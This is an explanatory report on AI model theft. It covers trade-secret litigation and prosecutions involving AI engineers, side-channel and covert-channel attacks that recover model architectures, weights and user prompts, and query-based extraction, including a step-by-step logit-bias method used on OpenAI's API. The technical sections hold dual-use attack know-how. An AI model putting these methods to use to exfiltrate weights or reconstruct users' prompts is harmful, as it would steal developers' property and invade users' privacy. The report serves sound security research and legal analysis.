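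xAI's revised complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, xAI claimed that OpenAI was lagging in reinforcement learning and post-training, which Li understood, and wanted secrets about the newly released Grok 4. This made it a case about algorithmic insights as well as code. On 15 June Lin dismissed it for good. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that the OpenAI engineers knew he might have done so. Asking candidates about their earlier work is routine, and she did not want to make employers potentially liable every time they did it.

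OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired any of xAI's secrets. xAI's separate suit against Li was still pending when the June ruling came out, and he has denied wrongdoing. A court could still find that he took secrets even though OpenAI was not responsible.

xAI would have had a much stronger case under the federal definition of misappropriation with evidence such as a recruiter's message asking for a particular file, or xAI's code on OpenAI's servers. A rival can also become liable after hiring someone, for instance if it uses a training recipe after the former employer has told it in writing that the recruit took the recipe.

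The weakness of Lin's approach is that the rival company holds much of the evidence of use, and a plaintiff usually gets access to it only if its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. xAI unsuccessfully asked for six more months to strengthen its claims. But a looser rule would let a company that had lost several researchers demand a competitor's internal records on little more than suspicion. It would also discourage companies from hiring anyone who had worked for a rival. Lin's rule seems better, though an employer that quietly benefits from secrets a recruit brings from a rival may never face a trial.

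### Where skill ends and a secret begins

An employee may take general skill and knowledge to the next job. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive protects the use of "experience and skills honestly acquired" in the normal course of employment, and American courts make a similar distinction between general skill and trade secrets. The prosecutor at Ding's trial told jurors that Ding had stolen because he wanted more than "his knowledge and experience could get him". The distinction was fairly easy to draw in his case because he had copied documents.

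Prosecuting Ding would have been much harder if he had left with nothing but his memory. He had told investors that he was one of only ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing technology. He may have been exaggerating, but in four years of working on Google's software he must have learned a great deal that he could lawfully use elsewhere.

Suppose an engineer who has spent two years on reinforcement learning at one laboratory joins another. She brings several kinds of knowledge:

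- She can tell from a few graphs that a training run is going wrong, and has a good sense of what to try. This is skill.
- She knows how to apply methods that other laboratories have published. These are not secret, however she learned them.
- She remembers the exact mix of tasks and rewards that made her old employer's latest model much better at reasoning. This is probably a trade secret if the employer kept it confidential and rivals could not readily work it out.
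- She knows that a promising method failed after three months of expensive tests. This could also be a trade secret, because it would save a rival the same three months. But no court can make her forget it, and it would be strange to require her to recommend an experiment that she expects to fail.

In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that former employees could be liable for using a confidential client list whether they had written it down or memorized it. A client list has clearer boundaries than a researcher's knowledge of what works in training, which comes from published papers, failed experiments, colleagues' remarks and personal judgement. The researcher may not know which of these led her to an idea.

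This makes theft hardest to identify when it involves algorithmic insights that people carry in their heads. The former employer has to describe the secret precisely enough to separate it from general expertise, but a more precise description is easier for a rival to avoid by changing a few details. Independent discovery is also plausible, because several laboratories often work on the same problem. Even a close resemblance between two training methods is therefore weak evidence of copying, unless the shared details are arbitrary or include the original's mistakes.

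An appeal ruling from outside AI may make such claims harder still. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, overturned a $40 million trade-secret verdict for Comet Technologies USA against XP Power. It held that the trial judge had wrongly told jurors that XP had to prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered (Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*). An AI developer suing in that circuit will therefore probably have to prove that rivals could not readily have found its insight by proper means, which is hard when someone else may publish the same method a few months later.

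Developers also have limited power to stop researchers from joining competitors. Besides the federal limits on injunctions, California, where Google and OpenAI are based, bans most agreements not to work for a rival. Its courts have also refused to block an employee from taking a new job merely because they would inevitably use their former employer's secrets there.

### Which insiders reach a courtroom

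Other recent American convictions also involve files or data, though they are less closely related to AI models. Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a southern Californian company, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research and development company. He received 46 months in prison for stealing technology that detects missile launches and helps fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles, according to the Justice Department. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served (The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*).

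An older case, closer to AI, is that of Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars before he became an executive at Uber. The Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* records that he pleaded guilty in 2020 to one of 33 counts of trade-secret theft and that a judge sentenced him to 18 months. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. A plea like this ends a case without a full trial, so the evidence on the remaining counts is never tested in public.

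A trial can establish facts that a survey of experts cannot. Ding's trial covered how the files left the company, whether they contained trade secrets and what he meant to do with them. To convict, jurors had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and a judge then checked whether the evidence supported their conclusions. The trial also showed how far an insider could get at a company with two-factor authentication, logged file transfers and automated monitoring.

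But Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding stored the files in his own account with Google, where the FBI later found them. He had someone scan his badge in front of a security camera, and he promoted his start-up at a public event while still working for Google. An insider who photographed a screen with a private phone, or remembered a training recipe, would have left far less evidence.

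Court cases are therefore weak evidence of how often insiders take AI technology or which methods they mostly use. They over-represent people who copy many files onto accounts that investigators can search, as well as defendants and companies within reach of American courts. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three of its subsidiaries (Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026)). Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before.

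## Side channels: what laboratory experiments have recovered

Someone who uses a side channel infers details of a model from measurements of a computer's timing, power use or radio emissions, without opening any files. Linwei Ding, by contrast, had to open Google's documents before he could copy them.

*Guess My Weight* (2026), a paper on recovering weights from physical measurements, notes that an attacker may want a network's architecture, its trained parameters or the data it is processing. The architecture and parameters belong to the developer. The data usually belongs to a user, so obtaining it invades that user's privacy but does not take the model.

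### Why computation leaks

Different operations take a chip different amounts of time and energy. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues timed several activation functions, the formulas a network applies to each neuron's total before passing it on. On a microcontroller, ReLU, which just replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds. The sigmoid function, which involves an exponential and a division, took 189 microseconds on average. An observer with a precise enough clock can therefore tell which function a network uses without seeing its code.

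The same approach can reveal the size of each layer. Suppose a simple chip calculates one neuron at a time. For each neuron it multiplies every input by a weight, which takes 1 microsecond per input, and then applies an activation function, which takes 10. An observer records this pattern:

- four short steps and a long one, six times over;
- then six short steps and a long one, three times over.

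Each long step marks the end of a neuron's computation, so the network has nine neurons. The first six take four inputs each and the last three take six each, so the last three are probably a separate layer that receives the outputs of the first six. The network would then have four inputs, a layer of six neurons and an output layer of three, which makes (4 × 6) + (6 × 3) = 42 weights. The observer has learned the architecture but not the values of the weights.

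If every layer had four neurons, all the groups would look alike and the observer could not tell where one layer ended. Batina and colleagues had this problem with real networks and solved it by testing whether a neuron's measurements matched the network's original inputs or the previous neurons' results.

Weights leak because a chip's power use also depends slightly on the numbers it handles. On a simple microcontroller, loading a number takes more power when its binary form contains more ones. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, predict how the power should vary across inputs, and compare the prediction with the measurements. With enough measurements, the correct guess fits best. The attacker can also test each weight separately. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so testing ten weights one by one takes at most 2,560 guesses, while guessing all ten together could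 take about 10^24.

### Learning the architecture

In *Cache Telepathy* (2018), Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas counted a target network's repeated steps on an ordinary Intel processor. Their attacking program ran on the same processor and shared its cache, a small, fast memory. The program timed its own use of the cache to tell when the network was running particular pieces of code.

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and standard software divides large matrices into blocks of a known size. In a simple network, the number of multiplications gives the number of layers, and the number of blocks gives their approximate width. For example, an observer who counts eight blocks of 512 rows each can infer that the matrix has about 4,096 rows. For VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, Yan and colleagues reduced more than 10^35 possible architectures to 16. They had to know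 which mathematical software the target used, and for small matrices they could find only a range of sizes.

DeepSniffer, published by Hu and colleagues in 2020, targeted a graphics chip, NVIDIA's K40, rather than a processor. It combined electromagnetic measurements with monitoring of the traffic between the chip and its memory. According to *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), which compares earlier attacks, DeepSniffer recovered the arrangement of the layers but not their detailed settings.

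Kurian and colleagues recovered those settings from Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs small models inside devices. They held a probe over the chip and compared the signal from each layer with the signals of 5,530 possible layer configurations. Across 18 published models with 28 to 242 layers, they got 99.91 per cent of the settings right. Their mistakes were small, such as identifying a layer of 965 neurons as one of 963. The method doesn't recover any weights, and it takes about three hours per layer, so the largest of these models would take about a month.

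These attackers needed physical access to the chip or had to run a program on the same processor. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) considers a customer who rents part of a data-centre GPU while someone else uses another part. NVIDIA's monitoring software lets ordinary users read the power use and temperature of the whole physical chip, even when the cloud provider has divided it between customers. Transformers produced a distinctive staircase pattern in these readings, because each new word gave the model more text to process.

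Two minutes of readings from an NVIDIA A40 were enough to identify which of four families a language model came from, with an average accuracy of 89 per cent. Within two families, the researchers also determined the number of layers or attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer) with 100 per cent accuracy. These results are less impressive than they sound because the test covered only eight public models, the classifier had trained on readings from all of them, and one of the perfect scores came from telling just two models apart. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that customers with more sensitive work should disable these readings.

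### Learning the weights

Weights are much harder to recover than an architecture because there are so many of them. Batina and colleagues recovered individual weights to within about 0.01 from an 8-bit microcontroller with its casing opened, using 1,000 measurements in each test. They also reported success on a more modern 32-bit chip, but Kurian and colleagues list weight extraction from that chip as unsuccessful.

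An attacker may not need every bit of a model's weights to imitate it. In DeepSteal (2022), Rakin and colleagues learned some of the bits by exploiting a weakness in computer memory, in which rapid access to some cells disturbs their neighbours. They then trained a substitute model consistent with those bits. It correctly classified more than 90 per cent of a standard set of small images.

Later work recovered weights from GPUs. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack called BarraCUDA on NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots and cameras. The attackers had physical access to the device, knew the network's architecture and could choose its inputs, but they still needed about 15 million measurements over ten days.

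*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of attack much more efficient. It targeted Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that do most of the matrix multiplication in large models. Earlier work had modelled the power use of a single thread, or stream of calculations, while *Kraken* modelled all 32 threads that a GPU runs together and combined measurements from different moments when the chip used the same weight. It recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano. This typically took a few hundred thousand measurements or fewer, and in one example about 10,000.

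Horvath and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on an RTX 4090 graphics card, with an antenna one metre away behind glass. They targeted one weight in each of three matrices and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before it. That left 5,106 possible values. After two million measurements, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The experiment shows that weights affect a chip's emissions even at that distance. But the researchers identified only one of the model's more than a billion weights exactly, and they say that exploiting the leak is "not yet practical".

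### Learning what users ask

Attacks on language models served from shared hardware have worked better against users than against developers. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attacker who uses a different GPU from the victim. Both GPUs are in the same server and use its main memory, so the attacker's reads from that memory slow down when the victim's model is busy.

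The researchers could use these delays to rank answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. They tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They could also tell whether a model had refused a request, with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy when giving equal weight to refusals and other answers. Detecting a refusal may reveal that somebody asked about something sensitive, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model works.

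*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) discusses two other attacks, which reconstruct users' prompts. Language-model services often save intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. The second answer then starts sooner, so an attacker can infer that someone has recently sent a similar prompt.

*MoEcho* (2025) exploits mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens to different sub-networks. The choice depends on the text, so an observer who learns which sub-networks are active gets clues about what the user wrote. Small devices can leak inputs too. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered a model's inputs from the electromagnetic emissions of the Edge TPU, the chip whose layer settings Kurian and colleagues recovered.

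None of these attackers takes the model, but a prompt can contain someone else's technology. If an engineer pasted an unpublished training recipe into a rival's chatbot, anyone who reconstructed the prompt would obtain an algorithmic insight.

### When a planted device sends the weights out

A covert channel differs from a side channel in that someone has planted hardware or software to send data out. The transmission contains the weights, so the receiver doesn't have to infer them.

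Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, demonstrated this with a hardware Trojan, a hidden change that a chip's designer or manufacturer could make. The Trojan read the weights from memory and slightly altered the opening signal of each Wi-Fi transmission to carry one extra byte. Ordinary receivers worked as usual, while a special receiver within Wi-Fi range collected the bytes. The Trojan increased the share of the test chip's logic in use from 31 to 32 per cent, so it would be very hard to find by inspection.

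The channel carried about 3,105 bytes per second. A model that recognises handwritten digits took 79 seconds to send, and a 22-megabyte image classifier took just under two hours. With a weak signal, the receiver had to collect nine copies and take the most common value of each bit, which would extend the two-hour transfer to about 18 hours. The prototype demonstrated the transmission but not a complete compromised device, because the test board was too small to include a working AI chip and the researchers had to supply the weights from outside.

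The time grows in proportion to the size of the model:

time in seconds = (number of weights × bits per weight) ÷ (8 × bytes sent per second)

Kimi K3's published weights, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about 16 years to recover by this method. If the sixteenfold compression that Brown and colleagues achieved on a small model also worked on this one, the time would fall to about a year. But the servers that run such models don't need to transmit over Wi-Fi, so the method mainly threatens models inside phones, cameras and other wireless devices.

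Brown and colleagues considered a more plausible covert channel for a large service. Their attacker has already broken into the server that runs the model and has to get the weights out over the network. The attacker opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the model's responses, so the data leaves in traffic the server is supposed to send.

Even a slow covert channel can carry a short secret. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* also tested communication between two cooperating tenants on separate GPUs, which reached 20 bits per second. At that rate, a 150-character sentence describing a training method would take one minute to send.

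### Would this work on a frontier model?

The table gives the main passive experiments that recovered something about a model.

| Experiment | Hardware | Attacker's position | What the attacker learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | 8-bit microcontroller | Probe at the opened chip | Architecture, and weights to within about 0.01 |
| Yan and colleagues | Intel processor | Program on the same processor | Architecture, narrowed to 16 candidates |
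| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | Probe over the chip | Architecture, 99.91% of settings |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | NVIDIA A40 GPU | Another customer on the same GPU | Model family, 89% on average, and some layer or head counts |
| Horvath and colleagues, close range | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe over the chip | All 288 weights in one layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, longer range | RTX 4090 graphics card | Antenna one metre away | One weight exactly and two shortlists, with neighbouring weights known |

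These experiments recovered many weights only when researchers put a probe next to the chip. Pankner and colleagues describe attacks that depend on such easy physical access as "not feasible in cloud or data center environments". That is a little too strong, because an employee or a state's agent might get a probe into a data centre, and RAND's experts gave the best-equipped states some chance of success with side channels. But anyone who can handle a running server may have easier ways to take the weights.

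Standard hardware gives a developer little protection, because an attacker can buy the same chip and practise on it. The main obstacle for an attacker is the model's size. Kimi K3 has about ten billion times as many parameters as the layer that Horvath and colleagues recovered. One set of recordings can cover many weights, so the number of measurements need not grow that fast, but the computation does. Horvath and colleagues estimate that finding a single weight in Llama 3.2 1B could mean testing up to 2^44 (about 18 trillion) possibilities when the neighbouring weights are unknown.

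The close-range attack also relied on setting most of the inputs to zero. An attacker can't do that with a language model, which converts each token into a fixed list of numbers. Large services also divide a model between many chips and process many customers' requests together, so a probe on one chip would pick up only part of the model, mixed with other activity.

A partial copy of a model is usually worth little, and Brown and colleagues assume it is far less valuable than a full one. Horvath and colleagues point out an exception for models adapted with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Many companies adapt public models this way, and an attacker who can download the public model needs only the extra weights. There would still be far more than 288 of them, but they are a more realistic target than an entire frontier model.

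Architecture is a more realistic target too, since a few dozen settings can describe a very large network. But in these experiments, attackers mostly matched a signal to something they already knew. Chaudhuri and colleagues chose between familiar models. Kurian and colleagues could identify new combinations of layers, but only if they could run each type of layer themselves. Before Moonshot AI published Kimi Delta Attention, an attacker using these methods would have had nothing to compare it with. Side channels therefore seem more likely to reveal a design fact, such as the number of layers, than the new idea that makes a design valuable.

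### Spying from outside the building

A person taking measurements with an antenna may never touch the developer's computers or enter its premises. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is then little help, because it requires access to a computer. The developer would have to rely on trade-secret law and argue that the measurement was an improper means of acquiring the secret.

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over aerial photographs. In March 1969 two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas, and took 16 photographs for a client they refused to name. DuPont planned to make methanol there by a secret, unpatented process, and the unfinished plant had no roof. DuPont sued, arguing that a skilled person could work out the process from the photographs.

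The Christophers replied that they had flown in public airspace, broken no aviation rule, deceived nobody and betrayed no confidence. A federal appeals court held in *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970) that their method was improper anyway. The opinion allows reverse engineering and independent research, but a company may not avoid that work by taking the process without permission while the owner is making reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The judges thought a temporary roof would have cost DuPont an enormous amount just to stop a "school boy's trick".

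The ruling is a limited precedent because the court was predicting how Texas judges would apply Texas law, and it decided only that DuPont had a valid claim, not that it had proved it. But its reasoning fits the later federal definition of improper means, which includes espionage. Pointing an antenna at a rival's servers from outside a data centre to recover an unreleased model would probably count as improper means.

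The developer would still have to show reasonable precautions. Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would stop the leak at a distance. Under the 1970 opinion, a company may need "ordinary fences and roofs", but not an "impenetrable fortress". While the attack remains impractical, a court is unlikely to expect every developer to install shielding. If criminals began using the attack, a court might treat shielding as an ordinary precaution.

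The result changes when the attacker owns the device. If someone buys a camera with a model inside and measures its chip at home, American law generally treats this as lawful reverse engineering, because they lawfully possess the product. In the 1970 opinion, the court wrote that a competitor "can and must" look at rival products. European law also allows this unless the buyer has a valid legal duty not to. Side channels have worked best against models in devices, where the law is most likely to permit the measurement, and worst against guarded data centres, where it would most clearly be espionage.

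A hardware Trojan is easier to judge. A manufacturer that secretly alters a customer's chip to transmit the customer's weights uses deception and electronic espionage, and the receiver gets a copy of the weights themselves. With the required intent, this would also be the federal crime of trade-secret theft.

The cloud customer who reads a shared GPU's power use is the hardest to classify. The readings are open to every customer, so after *Van Buren* it would be difficult to call reading them unauthorised access to a computer. But the Christophers lost even though nothing hid what they looked at. A developer could argue that the customer used the readings to spy on its model, and might point to the cloud provider's terms if they forbid this. However, NVIDIA recommends turning the readings off for sensitive work, and a judge might ask why the developer ran a secret model on part of a shared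 GPU with the readings still on.

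## Recovering a model's parameters by querying it

Every answer a model gives depends on its parameters, so a customer who can only send it questions still gets some information about them. If the model is small and its answers are detailed, the customer can work out every parameter with school algebra.

### Solving for a small model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated this on logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability p:

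p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Anyone can undo the conversion. The logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), known as the log-odds, equals the original total:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each probability the service returns gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all if no query is redundant.

Suppose a model has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. A customer who knows none of these numbers sends three queries:

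| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the bias from the last two results gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The customer now has the whole model and no longer needs to pay for queries.

Tramèr and colleagues trained models on public data to stand in for a victim's. They copied yes-or-no logistic regressions with 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform at the time. On Amazon's service, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a larger model that recognised handwritten digits.

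They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters. Its equations are not linear, so they searched for parameter values that fitted the network's answers instead of solving for the parameters directly. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96 per cent of test inputs.

When the service returned only a yes or no, Tramèr and colleagues could still copy most models closely, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. The amount of training data made no difference, since a logistic regression trained on a billion records has no more unknowns than one trained on a thousand. The attack is attractive to a thief because the effort it takes depends on the number of parameters, not on how much work went into finding good ones.

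### Three standards for a copy

A copied model can resemble the original in different ways. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three goals:

- Task accuracy means that the copy gets the right answers.
- Fidelity means that the copy gives the same answers as the original on some set of inputs, including the original's mistakes.
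- Functional equivalence means that the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input.

Suppose a model classifies 90 out of 100 images correctly. A copy that gives the same 100 answers has 100 per cent fidelity and 90 per cent accuracy. Those figures are reversed for a copy that classifies all 100 images correctly. Even the first copy may not be functionally equivalent to the original, because the two might disagree on other images.

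Someone who wants a useful product needs accuracy, and can often get it by training a new model on the original's answers. Learning what is inside the original requires functional equivalence or something close to it.

Even a functionally equivalent copy need not have the same weights. If a network uses ReLU, anyone can double the weights going into a neuron and halve the weights coming out without changing any output. Reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can at best find one of many networks that behave identically.

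They also proved that some networks are impractical to copy, such as one that returns zero for every input outside a tiny region. With 8-bit inputs, a two-layer network of this kind only 30 neurons wide could require about 10^24 queries. They designed these networks to be hard to copy, and ordinary training may not produce anything similar. But a model with a deliberately hidden trigger would pose the same problem, because a copy could match it on millions of queries and still lack the trigger.

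### Finding the kinks in a ReLU network

For many ordinary networks, an attacker can do much better than these worst cases. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the task like breaking a cipher by choosing messages, studying their encrypted forms and working out the key. Cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers to resist this kind of attack, but nobody designs neural networks to resist it.

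The attack relies on the shape of the ReLU function. A ReLU neuron contributes nothing when its total input is negative, and contributes in proportion to that total when it is positive. The network's output is therefore made up of straight pieces that meet at kinks, and each kink is a point where a neuron switches on or off.

Take a network with two inputs and one neuron:

output = 3 × ReLU(2x + 4y − 4)

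An attacker who holds y at 0 and slowly raises x sees an output of zero until x reaches 2. After that, the output rises by 6 for each unit of x. If the attacker holds x at 0 and raises y, the output starts to rise when y reaches 1, by 12 per unit. These four numbers are enough to write down a copy:

output = ReLU(6x + 12y − 12)

The copy gives the same output as the original for every input. The attacker can't tell that the original weights were 2 and 4 followed by a 3, because other weights would produce the same outputs.

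A larger network has many kinks, and the attacker recovers the first layer by measuring how the slope changes at each one. The attacker can then calculate what that layer does to any input, account for its effect, and repeat the process on the second layer.

Because other neurons also contribute to the slope, the attacker can see how much the slope changes at a kink, but not on which side of it the neuron is switched on. Each neuron has two possibilities, so a layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and each extra neuron doubles the number. Later researchers replaced searching through these combinations with methods that run in polynomial time, where the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) credits that line of work with extracting a network of 1.2 million parameters.

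The largest network in the 2020 experiments had about 100,000 parameters and recognised handwritten digits. The attack took about three million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about three parts in a hundred million. To get this precision, the researchers had to know the architecture, be able to input any numbers they chose, and see the full output, calculated with 64 bits per number.

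### How far the ReLU attacks have come

Since 2020, researchers have relaxed some of these conditions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the attack to a variant of ReLU and to services that return only the few highest scores. Other researchers have tried to recover parameters when the service returns only a label, such as "cat". According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the first such attack took exponential time and worked only on limited models. A later one was supposed to run in polynomial time, but the paper questions whether it does.

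Depth is still a serious obstacle. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to recover neurons' weights up to scale had worked on three layers at most, and proposes ways to go further. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (October 2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues gave their attack information that no customer would have, including the network's internal activations. They still recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial test network when it used ReLU. With Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of erasing them, they recovered between 51 and 57. The difference makes sense, because information that ReLU has erased can't reach the output.

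Low numerical precision is another obstacle. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and work only on relatively small or simple networks, so they don't apply to the 16-bit image models it studies. Kimi K3's parameters are mostly four-bit, and it has more than two million times as many as the 1.2-million-parameter network.

Defences against these attacks are also at an early stage. Kurian and Aysu proposed training networks so that their parameters are harder to extract, and described this as the first defence of its kind. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports an attack that defeats it.

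### Why a language model's scores reveal its width

Language models are harder to attack this way. They accept discrete tokens, so an attacker can't raise an input by a tiny amount and watch for a kink. They also contain attention and other components that the ReLU attacks were not designed for. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) avoided most of these problems by starting at the output and attacking only the last layer.

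By the time a transformer reaches its last layer, it has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. The number h is the model's hidden size, or width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W to produce one logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden vector

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, for example, 4,096 hidden numbers determine 32,000 logits. The logits therefore can't all vary independently, and the pattern in them reveals h, the length of the hidden vector.

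Here is a model with five tokens and a hidden size of 2. The attacker sees only the three columns of logits.

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

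The third column is exactly twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also add a column that is a combination of the first two. This means the table of logits has rank 2, and the rank gives the hidden size.

In a real model, rounding errors slightly blur this pattern. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much each independent direction contributes to the data. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the contributions fall sharply after almost exactly 2,048 directions.

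Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on six open models and estimated the hidden dimension to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, the attack gave 757 instead of 768. Inspecting the model showed that it effectively used only 757 dimensions at its normal precision, so the attack had correctly measured the number in use.

### Getting the scores from an API

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned all of a model's logits. OpenAI's service returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a "logit bias", which adds a chosen number to the logits of particular tokens. Customers use this, for example, to prevent a model from using certain words.

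Together, these two features were enough to recover every token's logit relative to that of the originally most likely token. The attacker adds a large bias to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the original top token. Suppose the attacker adds 20 to one token's logit, and the API then returns a log-probability of −1 for that token and −18 for the original top token. The difference is 17, and subtracting the bias of 20 leaves −3, so the token's true logit is 3 below the original top token's. The attacker repeats this, four tokens at a time, until every token is covered.

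For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the hidden size, h, can save money by measuring slightly more than h tokens on slightly more than h prompts. This takes about a million queries for a model with a hidden size of 2,048.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five models that were available on 1 January 2024:

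| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models, which suggests it still considered this single number worth protecting. The researchers extracted the last layer of only two models, ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. They could also tell from those models' logits which of two common normalisation methods the models used.

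### What remains unknown about the last layer

The attacker can use the columns of logits to recover a version of W as well as its width. In the five-token example, the attacker can take the first two columns as a matrix. This matrix equals W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden vectors, which the attacker doesn't know.

More answers won't remove this uncertainty. For any invertible h × h matrix G,

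W × hidden vector = (W × G) × (G⁻¹ × hidden vector)

A model with W × G as its last layer, and earlier layers adjusted to match, could produce identical logits. To check their matrices for ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues first had to find the G that aligned each one with the real matrix. The remaining error was then typically below 0.001.

Most transformers leave slightly less uncertainty about W, because they scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer. The possible hidden vectors then lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into an ellipsoid. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, fitted this ellipsoid for a toy model with a hidden size of 64 and recovered W up to a rotation. The rotation can't be recovered from logits, because rotating the hidden vectors and rotating W to match leaves every logit unchanged.

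The last layer is a small part of a large model and can't produce text without the other layers. In LLaMA 7B it has 4,096 × 32,000 entries, or about 131 million, roughly 2 per cent of the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning this layer, but considered it the first precise information anyone had taken from a deployed transformer.

### A second team finds the same weakness

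Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024. The singular values of this data fell sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, and they took this range as an upper limit on the model's hidden size. They guessed the true size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted answers would make the estimate too high.

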